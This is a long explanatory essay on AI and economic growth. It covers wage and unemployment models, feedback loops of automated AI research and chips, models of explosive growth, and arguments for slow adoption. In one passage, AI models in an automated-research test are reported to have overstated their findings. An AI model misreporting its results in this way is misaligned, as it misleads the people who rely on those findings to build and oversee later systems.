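Unemployment at 10 percent would mean about 10 million more unemployed Americans than in November 2026. Counting people who have given up looking for work would not close much of this gap. Even if AI caused the labour force's entire decline of a million people over the past year, counting them as unemployed would raise the rate only to about 4.6 percent.

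The warning about entry-level jobs has a little more support. In eleven months, the shortfall in young people's employment relative to less exposed occupations grew from 15 to 19 percent. At that pace it would reach about 36 percent by May 2030, still well short of the half in Amodei's warning. His figure was also for jobs that disappear, whereas this shortfall can grow even if employment only rises more slowly than in less exposed occupations.

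Amodei's warning could still prove right. American unemployment doubled from 5 to 10 percent during the recession of 2007 to 2009, so a rise that began in 2028 could still happen in time. In the extreme scenario, unemployment is 11.9 percent at the start of 2030, which is within Amodei's range. But that scenario assumes that AI performs half of today's cognitive work within little more than three years, that no new tasks emerge for people, and that office workers can hardly ever change occupation. Even with very rigid wages, the rate reaches only 15.2 percent. The upper half of Amodei's range would probably also require a severe recession, which the model leaves out. The lower half is possible, but it seems at least as likely that wages fall and discouraged graduates stop looking for work, in which case unemployment might never reach 10 percent.

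### Why wages might rise before AGI and fall near it

Wages don't have to decline steadily even if AI keeps improving. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, 2024) describes a race between automation and capital accumulation. Automation pushes workers into fewer tasks, which lowers wages. But adding more machines makes the output of automated tasks abundant, so the tasks that still need people become more valuable.

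The race is easy to calculate in a simplified version of their model. Suppose machines can do a fraction φ of all tasks, and that one machine does as much of an automated task as one worker. With *K* machines, *L* workers and the same elasticity of substitution of 0.5 as in the Anthropic Institute's model, output and the wage are

*Y* = 1 / (φ²/*K* + (1 − φ)²/*L*) and *w* = ((1 − φ) × *Y* / *L*)².

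These formulas hold as long as people do only the tasks that machines can't. Once there are too few of those tasks to occupy every worker, workers and machines compete for the same work and the wage is 1, the same as in an economy without machines.

| Share of tasks automated | Wage with 10 machines per worker | Wage with 100 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 3.9 |
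| 70% | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| 80% | 3.7 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 30.5 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 18.8 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With 100 machines per worker, wages rise thirtyfold as the first 90 percent of tasks are automated, then fall back to their starting level as the last 10 percent are automated. High wages late in the process are therefore not evidence that wages will stay high after AGI.

Wages also depend on how quickly automation arrives, because machines take years to build. In Korinek and Suh's main AGI scenario, full automation takes 20 years, and in a more aggressive one it takes five. The shorter the time, the less capital there is to support wages when automation becomes widespread. The Anthropic Institute's model gives a similar result. In its extreme scenario, the average wage in 2030 is 9.7 percent higher than without AI, but it would be 9.2 percent lower if investors supplied capital much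 less readily. An early AGI date is therefore worse for workers than a late one, even if AI ends up with the same abilities.

Korinek and Suh also consider a case in which wages never collapse. If there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, people may always find enough work that machines can't yet do. AGI as usually defined rules this out for cognitive work, because machines could then do all of it. Rapid growth wouldn't protect wages either. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper by Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18 percent a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income.

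Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) examines what happens to work once AI can do everything. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with energy production. Other work, which might include live theatre, is accessory, meaning that growth can continue without more of it. A growing economy then eventually automates all the bottlenecks, though people may keep some of the accessory work.

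More computing power then produces more output without more people. Wages no longer rise with the size of the economy, because nobody will pay a worker more than it costs to run the computers that could replace her. In the simplified model, output at full automation is *K* + *L*, so with 100 machines per worker the labour share is 1/101, or about 1 percent, compared with 55 percent when machines could do 90 percent of tasks. Restrepo's result is about the long run, when computing power has grown enormously. People could still be rich if they owned some of the computers.

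If the cost of computing sets wages, they won't necessarily be low when AGI arrives. If AGI costs four times as much as an accountant at first, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's definition allows, and its price halves every year, the accountant's job is safe for about two years. Plumbers and nurses might have longer, because AGI that does only cognitive work would make their labour scarcer, and their wages could keep rising until robots can do their jobs.

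## How AI progress and growth could speed each other up

In the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, Korinek and colleagues choose how capable AI becomes and then calculate what happens to output and wages. But how capable AI becomes depends partly on earlier AI, which can help write its successors' software, help design and make the chips they run on, and produce the income that pays for both. If these feedback loops are strong enough, AI and the economy could accelerate together. How much of that happens before AGI depends on how long each loop takes.

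### AI improves AI software

The software of an AI system includes its algorithms, its code and the data used to train it. Researchers improve it by having ideas and testing them in experiments, which use a lot of computing power. The improved system does the same things more cheaply, or works better at the same cost. People made such improvements for years without much help from AI. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), between 2019 and 2026 better algorithms made it 700 times faster to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2.

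When AI does AI research, each improved model can help build the next. Chan, Winter and colleagues argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that this loop can run especially fast, because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost as soon as it has one. They also estimate how many AI systems a company could run as researchers. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The leading companies employ only thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's models, and that the company would use all its chips for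 research, leaving none to serve customers.

Several things could break this loop. Good ideas may become harder to find, and millions of AI researchers may have too few chips to run their experiments. AI developers are running short of internet text to train on. Large training runs can take three months or more, no matter how clever the researchers are. Some parts of research may also stay hard to automate for a long time.

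### When progress accelerates and when it fades

Chan and colleagues describe the loop with an equation from semi-endogenous growth theory, in which new ideas come from research but each further idea takes more research than the last. The economist Charles Jones introduced this approach in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers and a positive β, the growth rate of *A* falls as *A* rises.

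Full automation changes this because a company whose software becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, continues at a steady rate if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller. Economists often express this condition as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, which has to be above 1 for progress to accelerate.

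Recent estimates suggest that better software alone doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. Starting from there, the equation gives these times for later doublings, in months:

| Doubling of software quality | Fading (λ − β = −0.3) | Steady (λ = β) | Accelerating (λ − β = 0.39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3rd | 6.8 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 6th | 12.7 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| 9th | 23.8 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
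| All nine together | 107 | 41 | 17 |

The accelerating column is an example from Chan and colleagues. In it, progress after 17 months is more than ten times as fast as today, so what now takes a year takes about five weeks.

The numbers behind that column are uncertain. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from the history of three fields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the fields the 90 percent range extends below 1, and in one it reaches down to 0.38. The example also sets λ at 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. That is hard to believe, because researchers often duplicate each other's work, and Jones's theory normally limits λ to at most 1. If λ is lowered to 1 and the ratio stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17, so this correction matters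 less than the uncertainty about *r*.

The historical data also come from years when computing power was growing very fast, so some gains that look like better software may have been possible only because of more chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind current language models, helps a lot in large training runs and much less in small ones. On the other hand, most estimates of *r* ignore improvements made after the main training run, which have been substantial. Overall, *r* seems more likely than not to be above 1, but not far above it.

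### Acceleration before full automation

The loop could also start to accelerate while people still do much of the research. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up even if the number of people and chips stays the same. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Tripling the efficiency of AI software raises the index by about 7 points. For progress to keep up its pace without more people or chips, a 7-point gain must in turn triple research effort. That works out to about 15 percent more effort per point, measured in logarithms.

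The best available figure is a productivity gain of about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. Anthropic's best models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic engineers reported that Claude had made them four times as productive (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Reaching the threshold would have required about a twelvefold increase. Even fourfold is probably an overestimate, and human work is only one input to research.

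The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on the assumption that software efficiency and the resources for research both tripled each year. If software instead improves tenfold a year, as one estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues has it, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and the engineers' reports would put Anthropic above it. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. Their claim that it is getting stronger looks much safer than their claim that it is not yet self-sustaining.

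They also show how the loop could accelerate without much effect on the economy. AI learns most easily from tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making a program run faster. It might therefore become far better at improving its own algorithms while making slow progress at running a hospital ward or negotiating a contract. The software loop needs only the ability to improve algorithms. In that case, AI research could accelerate explosively while GDP grew at its usual rate, as Yudkowsky expected for different reasons.

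### How long a round takes

In the accelerating column of the table, the ninth doubling takes about 16 days. Each later doubling is shorter, and after 19 months the equation gives infinitely good software. Nobody expects that, but the result shows that the equation must stop describing reality at some point.

One reason, given by Ord (2026) in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is that the equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI researchers have to finish a better system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time it takes to build each new system the generation time, and proves that capability can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

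Growth can still be extremely fast. Suppose every generation takes three months, and AI improves twofold in the first, fourfold in the second and sixteenfold in the third. If this pattern continues, AI improves faster than any exponential, but its level is still finite at every date. In the 17-month example, there would be time for fewer than six three-month generations, so each would have to produce roughly one and a half doublings instead of one. Companies might manage that, and they can also improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch. The time each generation takes is therefore a good reason to doubt the end of the curve, but a much weaker reason to doubt its first year.

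Ord also points out that making AI cheaper to run gives a company more AI workers but doesn't make them more intelligent. The usual models describe this growth in labour, so they may underestimate what is possible if AI also becomes more intelligent.

### AI improves chips

In the chip loop, engineering work, factories and equipment produce more computation per dollar and more chips each year. Companies can use the extra chips to train larger models and to run more experiments and more copies of an AI engineer, which then work on the next chip.

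AI already helps design chips, but each round of this loop takes years. Engineers have to finish the design, a factory has to make the chips, and a new factory takes years to build. A better chip design also helps only with new purchases, whereas better software improves every chip a company already owns. The world's AI chip capacity doubles about every seven months, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use. That growth mostly reflects how much companies spend, so it isn't evidence that the loop is already strong.

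The loop would be much stronger if AI could also run the factories, which requires robots. Without them, AI can produce a design in an afternoon, but building it has to wait for construction workers and machine tools. Electricity shortages could also slow the loop, and chips will eventually reach physical limits.

### Output pays for more machines

The slowest loop runs through the whole economy. Machines and workers produce output, people consume part of it and invest the rest in new machines, and the new machines produce more. This has gone on for centuries without causing explosive growth, because machines need workers. If the number of machines doubles but the number of workers doesn't, each machine produces less.

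Machines that could also do the workers' jobs would remove this limit. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of economic models, concludes that automating production alone would accelerate growth dramatically, because machines could then make more machines.

The arithmetic is simple. In a fully automated economy, the growth rate is

growth = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wears out.

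The Anthropic Institute's model has about 29 cents of annual output for each dollar of capital. If people reinvest a quarter of output and 5 percent of machines wear out each year, growth is 0.25 × 0.29 − 0.05, or about 2 percent. Automation alone would keep growth from declining as machines accumulate, but it wouldn't make growth explosive. For 30 percent growth, people might have to reinvest half of output in machines that produce 80 cents a year per dollar, even if only 10 percent of the machines wear out each year. Those machines would produce output equal to their own cost in 15 months. A heavily used AI chip may do that, but a power station or a steelworks does not. Explosive growth therefore requires better machines as well as more of them, which means it also depends on the research loops.

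A smaller version of this loop is already running. When an AI company's revenue grows, it can buy more chips and train a better model, which brings in more revenue. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this can speed up AI progress before AI noticeably affects GDP. But for now, investors provide much of the money in advance, so the loop depends on their expectations.

### Davidson's model of 2023

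Tom Davidson modeled these loops together in *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The model is "compute-centric" because it assumes AI's abilities depend on effective compute, the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. In the model, as AI improves, companies spend more on it and it takes over a growing share of the research on software and chips.

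Davidson measured takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. This period ends at AGI, so it excludes later growth, which Christiano's doubling test can mix with growth before AGI. Davidson guessed that AI able to do all the tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 percent. If the computation in the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency grows threefold, effective compute increases by that much in three and a half years. Automated research shortens this time, while limits on money and chips lengthen it. Davidson gave roughly even odds that takeoff would last less than three years, and a one in four chance that it would last less than one.

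By that measure, the world may be close to the start of the takeoff. Korinek and colleagues' figure of 14 percent of all tasks for mid-2026 equals about 23 percent of cognitive tasks, the only ones AI affects in their model. But it includes tasks where AI only helps a person, so AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks by itself may still be a year or two away. If a three-year takeoff did start in mid-2026, it would end in mid-2029. That date depends heavily on the factor of 10,000, which was a judgement and could easily be 100 times too high or too low.

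### GATE and its forecast for 2027

Epoch AI followed a similar approach in *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy. One part converts investment in chips and research into effective compute. Another converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available to do them. The last part calculates output, which an imaginary planner divides between consumption, AI and other capital. The planner knows in advance how AI will develop and chooses the division that gives people the most valuable consumption over time.

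Scarce tasks hold output back in GATE almost as much as in the Anthropic Institute's model, since GATE's default elasticity of substitution is about 0.6. Even so, growth rises sharply long before AI can do every task. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, and that it reaches 30 percent a year when AI has automated between 50 and 70 percent of them. This matches Christiano's picture, in which weaker AI transforms the world before stronger AI arrives.

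Potlogea and Ho then added three assumptions meant to slow growth in their model. They assumed that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, that investors see a 50 percent chance that AI will never automate more than 30 percent of tasks, and that workers who lose their tasks to AI can't move to others. With all three changes, the modeled economy still grew 12 percent a year, about as fast as East Asian economies at their peak, when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks. Growth became explosive around full automation.

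With its default settings, GATE predicts that the world economy will grow by 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho thought this extremely unlikely when they published it, and it is even less likely now because world growth is still about 3 percent a year. To reach 23 percent, the world would have to add more than $20 trillion of output in 2027.

The forecast was already wrong in its first year. The planner in GATE invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, almost a quarter of world output and about sixty times what the four largest American technology companies invested that year in AI and everything else. It invests this much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so automating their work even slightly sooner is worth an enormous sum. Real investors don't know whether full automation is coming, and they can't expect to collect most of the gain. However, adding both of these to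 the model only lowered the first year's investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho saw the remaining gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It seems at least as likely that the model is missing a reason for caution.

The link between automation and growth could still hold even though the predicted date was wrong. When AI performs 30 percent of all work in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, growth is 15.4 percent, fairly close to GATE's 20 percent. The two differ more on when AI will do that much work. In GATE, people use AI for a task as soon as it is capable and worth the computing power, with no delay for diffusion, and robots are no harder to build than software.

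The economist Ben Golub, in a review for Epoch AI, praised GATE's treatment of chips and software but criticised how it combines people with AI. GATE uses a single fixed number for how well they complement each other, but an AI that starts by doing routine work for an experienced lawyer might later supervise or replace her. Golub also wanted more attention to new tasks that might appear as AI takes over old ones. He thought it wasn't obvious that AI companies do too little research, since they don't bear the consequences of the dangers they create.

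Other critics think the model is too cautious because it includes no productivity growth outside AI and can't produce an explosion in software alone. In the model, software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000 percent. Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional forecasts rather than its own predictions, and trusts the numbers much less than the general pattern. With some settings, the program also fails to find the planner's best choice, so Epoch AI advises users to change a setting slightly and check whether the result changes sharply. Results near full automation are especially suspect because growth there is many times faster than anything in the data behind the equations.

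### Why models of automated research disagree

In the Anthropic Institute's model, faster research hardly raises GDP by 2030. But *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that it can make growth explosive within six years. Anton Korinek is an author of both papers.

Much of the difference comes from the length of time and the kind of research being considered. Suppose new ideas normally raise the economy's productivity by 1 percent a year, and AI makes all researchers 30 percent more effective. Productivity then grows by 1.3 percent a year, and after three and a half years it is only about 1 percent higher than it would be without AI. This calculation includes no feedback into AI, and the Anthropic Institute's model also leaves out most of it.

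Davidson and colleagues model this feedback. Research in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Feedback loops that would fade on their own can then sustain each other. For example, suppose that a 1 percent improvement in software raises the pace of software progress by 0.8 percent and the pace of chip progress by 0.3 percent, while a 1 percent improvement in chips raises the pace of chip progress by 0.8 percent and the pace of software progress by 0.3 percent. Progress in either one alone would slow down, since 0.8 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1 percent, the pace of each rises by 1.1 percent, and progress accelerates.

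In a simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Growth keeps accelerating despite bottlenecks as long as automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

The result matters for the years before AGI because AI does so little outside software research at first. But six years is a long time compared with the early forecasts. If AI took over all software research at the end of 2027, the singularity in the simulation could come as late as the end of 2033, and by then AI would probably have been able to do most other cognitive work for years. The two papers are compatible because research feedback could add almost nothing to GDP by 2030 and still dominate growth a few years later.

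### How much AI research AI already does

Both simulations of explosive growth depend on AI that can do research without people. AI companies report rapid progress towards such AI. At Anthropic, according to figures from Chan and colleagues, AI wrote only a few percent of the approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. OpenAI's research organisation gets 3.1 working days of effort from AI agents for every eight hours of human work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The organisation's heaviest users each use more than $7,000 worth of AI a day at customer prices.

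These figures measure activity better than progress. For example, a researcher may start four agents on four experiments and throw away three of the results. OpenAI's figure also seems to conflict with its report that agents contributed less effort than people in June, unless "effort" means something different there or the use of agents rose very quickly afterwards.

Research also includes deciding what to try. Anthropic compared Claude's choices of what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models made the better choice half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, given rather vague instructions, trained a smaller model, Luna, in the stage that follows basic training. That counts as a round of the software loop, though Sol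 applied known methods to a weaker system.

Inventing a new method has proved much harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave models a problem that human researchers had recently solved. The researchers' method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains an AI by having it teach itself from its earlier mistakes. This method was new to the models, which had to find one of their own that improved performance as much. They could use thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' reports overstated their findings, which is a serious problem if such findings are used to build the next system. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method's gain. They also already had information about that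 method, so their results are weak evidence about whether models can invent one.

One method is a small sample, and human researchers don't produce a useful invention every time they spend a few thousand dollars on computing power either. But other tests had similar results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. When the company Prime Intellect had models compete to improve a training method without internet access, none found a fundamentally new one. Every part of the winning entries resembled something already in the literature. But the models differed widely in which experiments they chose and how well they interpreted noisy results.

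AI in late 2026 is good at the research work that takes up most of an engineer's day but poor at producing new methods. How much this slows the software loop depends on how often progress needs a new method. If most gains come from tuning known methods, AI can already supply many of those gains.

The gap could also close quickly. The length of the tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, and Chan and colleagues calculate that if this continues, by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects that take people several months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR report, found that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure. So the companies that use AI may know it can do research on its own some time before outsiders do.

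## Why growth could stay slow while AI improves fast

Some people who build AI expect it to produce double-digit economic growth soon. Dario Amodei has suggested 10 to 15 percent a year, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for an economy that doubles repeatedly in the 2030s. World growth is still ordinary, and in October the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) credited AI spending with keeping it near 3 percent (Stan, 2026, *IMF says AI investment is keeping global growth near 3%*).

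The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, agree that AI's capabilities are exploding. They still consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies. They accept that growth theory allows an explosion, because machines that replace workers remove labour as a limit on output. But they argue that double-digit growth requires five things at once:

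- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber attacks don't destroy much value.
- Automated research makes technology itself grow explosively.

If each of the five conditions had a 70 percent chance of holding and they were independent, all five would hold only 17 percent of the time. But AI that could automate most work would probably also be good at research and at defending computer networks, so the chance of all five holding would be higher than 17 percent.

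Moll and Imas also recommend asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before guessing a growth rate. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, it would have to average about 25 percent for the next ten to reach the same level. This is a useful check on careless predictions, but a tenfold increase feels absurd because people are used to an economy that grows by 2 percent a year.

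### A bet on growth through 2033

In August 2026 Moll and Andrew Ho bet that US output per person would not grow by 15 percent within a year at any time before the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen took the other side. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if real GDP per person in any quarter through the last quarter of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level reached in any quarter at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population.

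The odds are four to one. MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll, and Albanie and Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho, all adjusted for inflation. The bet settles as soon as official figures show a qualifying quarter. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) later listed Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and the economist Robin Hanson on Moll's. It put Moll's stake at $80,000 against $20,000.

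At these odds, betting on fast growth pays on average if its probability is above 20 percent. This threshold is only a rough guide to what the participants believe, because money would probably matter less to MacAskill in a world that had just become much richer, and nobody could collect after a catastrophe.

The threshold is also far above Moll's own baseline, so he would win even if growth peaked at 14 percent, which would be strong evidence against the view that 4 to 5 percent is reasonable. Even the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario might not settle the bet by 2030. In the scenario's last year, GDP grows by 15.4 percent, or about 14.8 percent per person if the population grows by half a percent.

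### What happens when half of all tasks become free

The main economic argument for slow growth is that production depends on "weak links", tasks whose scarcity holds back everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what happens if some tasks become completely free and nothing else changes. If those tasks used to account for a share *s* of all spending, output is multiplied by

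(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If half of tasks by cost become free (*s* = 0.5) and nobody can speed up the rest, output doubles at σ = 0.5, as it does when AI drafts unlimited contracts but people still have to approve them. At σ = 1 there is no limit, because more of the free tasks can always make up for the scarce ones. The same kind of production function gives these results when the improvement is smaller:

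| Change in half of all tasks | Output at σ = 0.3 | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as productive | × 1.34 | × 1.82 | × 3.2 |
| 100 times as productive | × 1.35 | × 1.98 | × 10 |
| 1 million times as productive | × 1.35 | × 2.00 | × 1,000 |
| Free | × 1.35 | × 2 | no limit |
| Free, and all workers move to the other half | × 2.7 | × 4 | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, almost all of the benefit comes from the first tenfold improvement, and further speed adds very little.

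The last row assumes that people originally did all the work and that those whose tasks became free can do the remaining ones equally well. The second assumption makes a large difference. Jones and Tonetti estimate that free cognitive labour, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise output by less than a fifth at their preferred elasticity of 0.3. That estimate leaves the displaced office workers idle. If they all moved into the remaining human work and were as productive there, output would rise by nearly half, even without any new machines.

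These are one-off gains, but they could still produce very fast growth for a while. Until somebody removes a bottleneck, it limits how far output can rise, but not how quickly output reaches that limit. Quadrupling output over 20 years takes growth of about 7 percent a year, while quadrupling it over five takes about 32 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) therefore count a burst of output from rapid automation as one of three ways AI could cause explosive growth.

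### Why spending moves to whatever stays costly

Moll and Imas's second condition, that people keep spending on what AI automates, depends on the same elasticity. Suppose half of all spending goes on things AI can make, and their price falls a hundredfold relative to everything else. At an elasticity of 0.5, people would buy ten times as much of them relative to other things. Spending on them would then be a tenth of spending on everything else, or about 9 percent of the total. At an elasticity of 1, people would buy a hundred times as much, and the share would stay at half.

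Care homes and schools take a growing share of spending because their productivity rises slowly while other things get cheaper, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. This shift lowers measured growth because each product counts in real GDP growth roughly in proportion to its share of spending. If the output of automated goods doubles every year while everything else grows by 2 percent, total growth is 51 percent when automated goods make up half of spending, about 11 percent when they make up 9 percent, and 3 percent when they make up 1 percent.

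Computers have followed part of this pattern. Their share of income in American private business fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to about 3 percent now. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's remark that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive. The fall in computers' share of income supports an elasticity below one, but it is surprisingly small given how cheap computers became, probably because firms kept finding new tasks for them, as they might for AI.

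Spending could also shift towards work that AI can do but customers want from a person. According to Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Imas argues that people will spend more on things they value partly because a person made them. Tom Cunningham, an economist who studies AI and growth, replies that over the last 200 years people have mostly done the opposite, giving up local tailors and musicians for factory clothes and recordings. He adds that even if people did prefer human teachers, the output of everything else would still double every year. He is right about the quantity of goods, but GDP could still grow slowly if those goods had become a tiny share of spending.

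Jobs contain bottlenecks too. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas gives the example of a software developer who writes code twice as fast but still has to attend meetings and wait for colleagues to review it. If writing code takes half her week, she saves only a quarter of her time. Similarly, radiologists have kept their jobs because they do more than read scans.

### How quickly people could remove the weak links

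Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas and those ideas allow more automation. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across American business since 1950, growth rises to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In that case, income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks must always be done by people.

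Jones (2026) presented a newer run in May, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in the fast case. Such a large difference within two months suggests that the exact figures deserve little weight. The fast case also starts with growth above 4 percent in 2020, about twice the actual US rate since then, so its dates are probably too early even if it describes the process correctly.

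In this model, even a small share of work that only people can do can greatly limit output. Suppose AI makes 95 percent of tasks free but people must always do the last 5 percent. At an elasticity of 0.3, output rises 3.6-fold if the number of people doing those tasks stays the same, and 72-fold if everyone else moves to those tasks. Growth then slows to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at half a percent a year. They suggest the last tasks might include comforting a patient with dementia through the night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten.

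Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern. In practice, companies would direct research at the bottlenecks, because removing them would be most profitable. Coey also points out that the model has no separate stock of digital workers and doesn't let AI improve itself independently of the wider economy. These are serious omissions for a forecast about AI. However, strong incentives don't guarantee quick results. Self-driving cars would have been very profitable, but companies needed more than 20 years to get from the driverless-car races of the 2000s to today's limited services.

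Much of the remaining disagreement is about robots. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that robots will match a typical person at general physical work around 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30 percent by 2040. If robots could do the remaining tasks, firms could expand those tasks by building more robots, and human labour would no longer limit growth even if the elasticity were low. The argument is sound, but the 2030 date is speculative, because progress on tests of software and mathematics is weak evidence about how soon a robot will be able to rewire a house safely.

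### How long adoption takes

Economy-wide automation also requires people to use the technology. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish three stages: better AI methods, useful products built with those methods, and adoption by organisations, which have to change how they work. They expect each stage to proceed at its own pace.

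Narayanan (2026) defended this view in a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* He thinks the comparison with normal technology holds unless there is some future break, such as AI that recursively improves itself. That exception covers much of what people forecasting AGI by 2030 expect, so he disagrees with them less about the present than about whether such a break is near. He also argues that recursive self-improvement should be taken seriously, but that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

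In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth. He expects government and subsidised sectors, such as universities, to be especially slow. Like Yudkowsky, he expects regulators to limit how quickly new medicines reach patients. He does expect AI to spread faster than electricity, which took up to forty years.

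An extra half a percentage point of annual growth makes the economy about 8 percent larger after 15 years than it would otherwise be, and 16 percent larger after 30. This is much more cautious than Moll and Imas's baseline, which adds two to three points to normal American growth. Cowen made his guess in February 2025, before AI agents could do much work. The improvement since then makes it look too low for the coming decades, but it still fits the present. Firms' use of AI is growing quickly, but Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026) and found that most firms use it only superficially, mainly by paying for subscriptions.

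Cowen's other reason is that growth has rarely strayed far from 2 percent, despite enormous changes in technology. Jones suggests that inventions such as electricity and semiconductors may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could be just the next such invention. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, Tamay Besiroglu answers that growth did accelerate after farming began and again with the Industrial Revolution. He adds that many poorer countries have grown by more than 10 percent a year while catching up with richer ones. Those countries show that an economy can build factories and train workers that quickly. They are weaker evidence about the richest countries, which can't copy technology that others have already developed.

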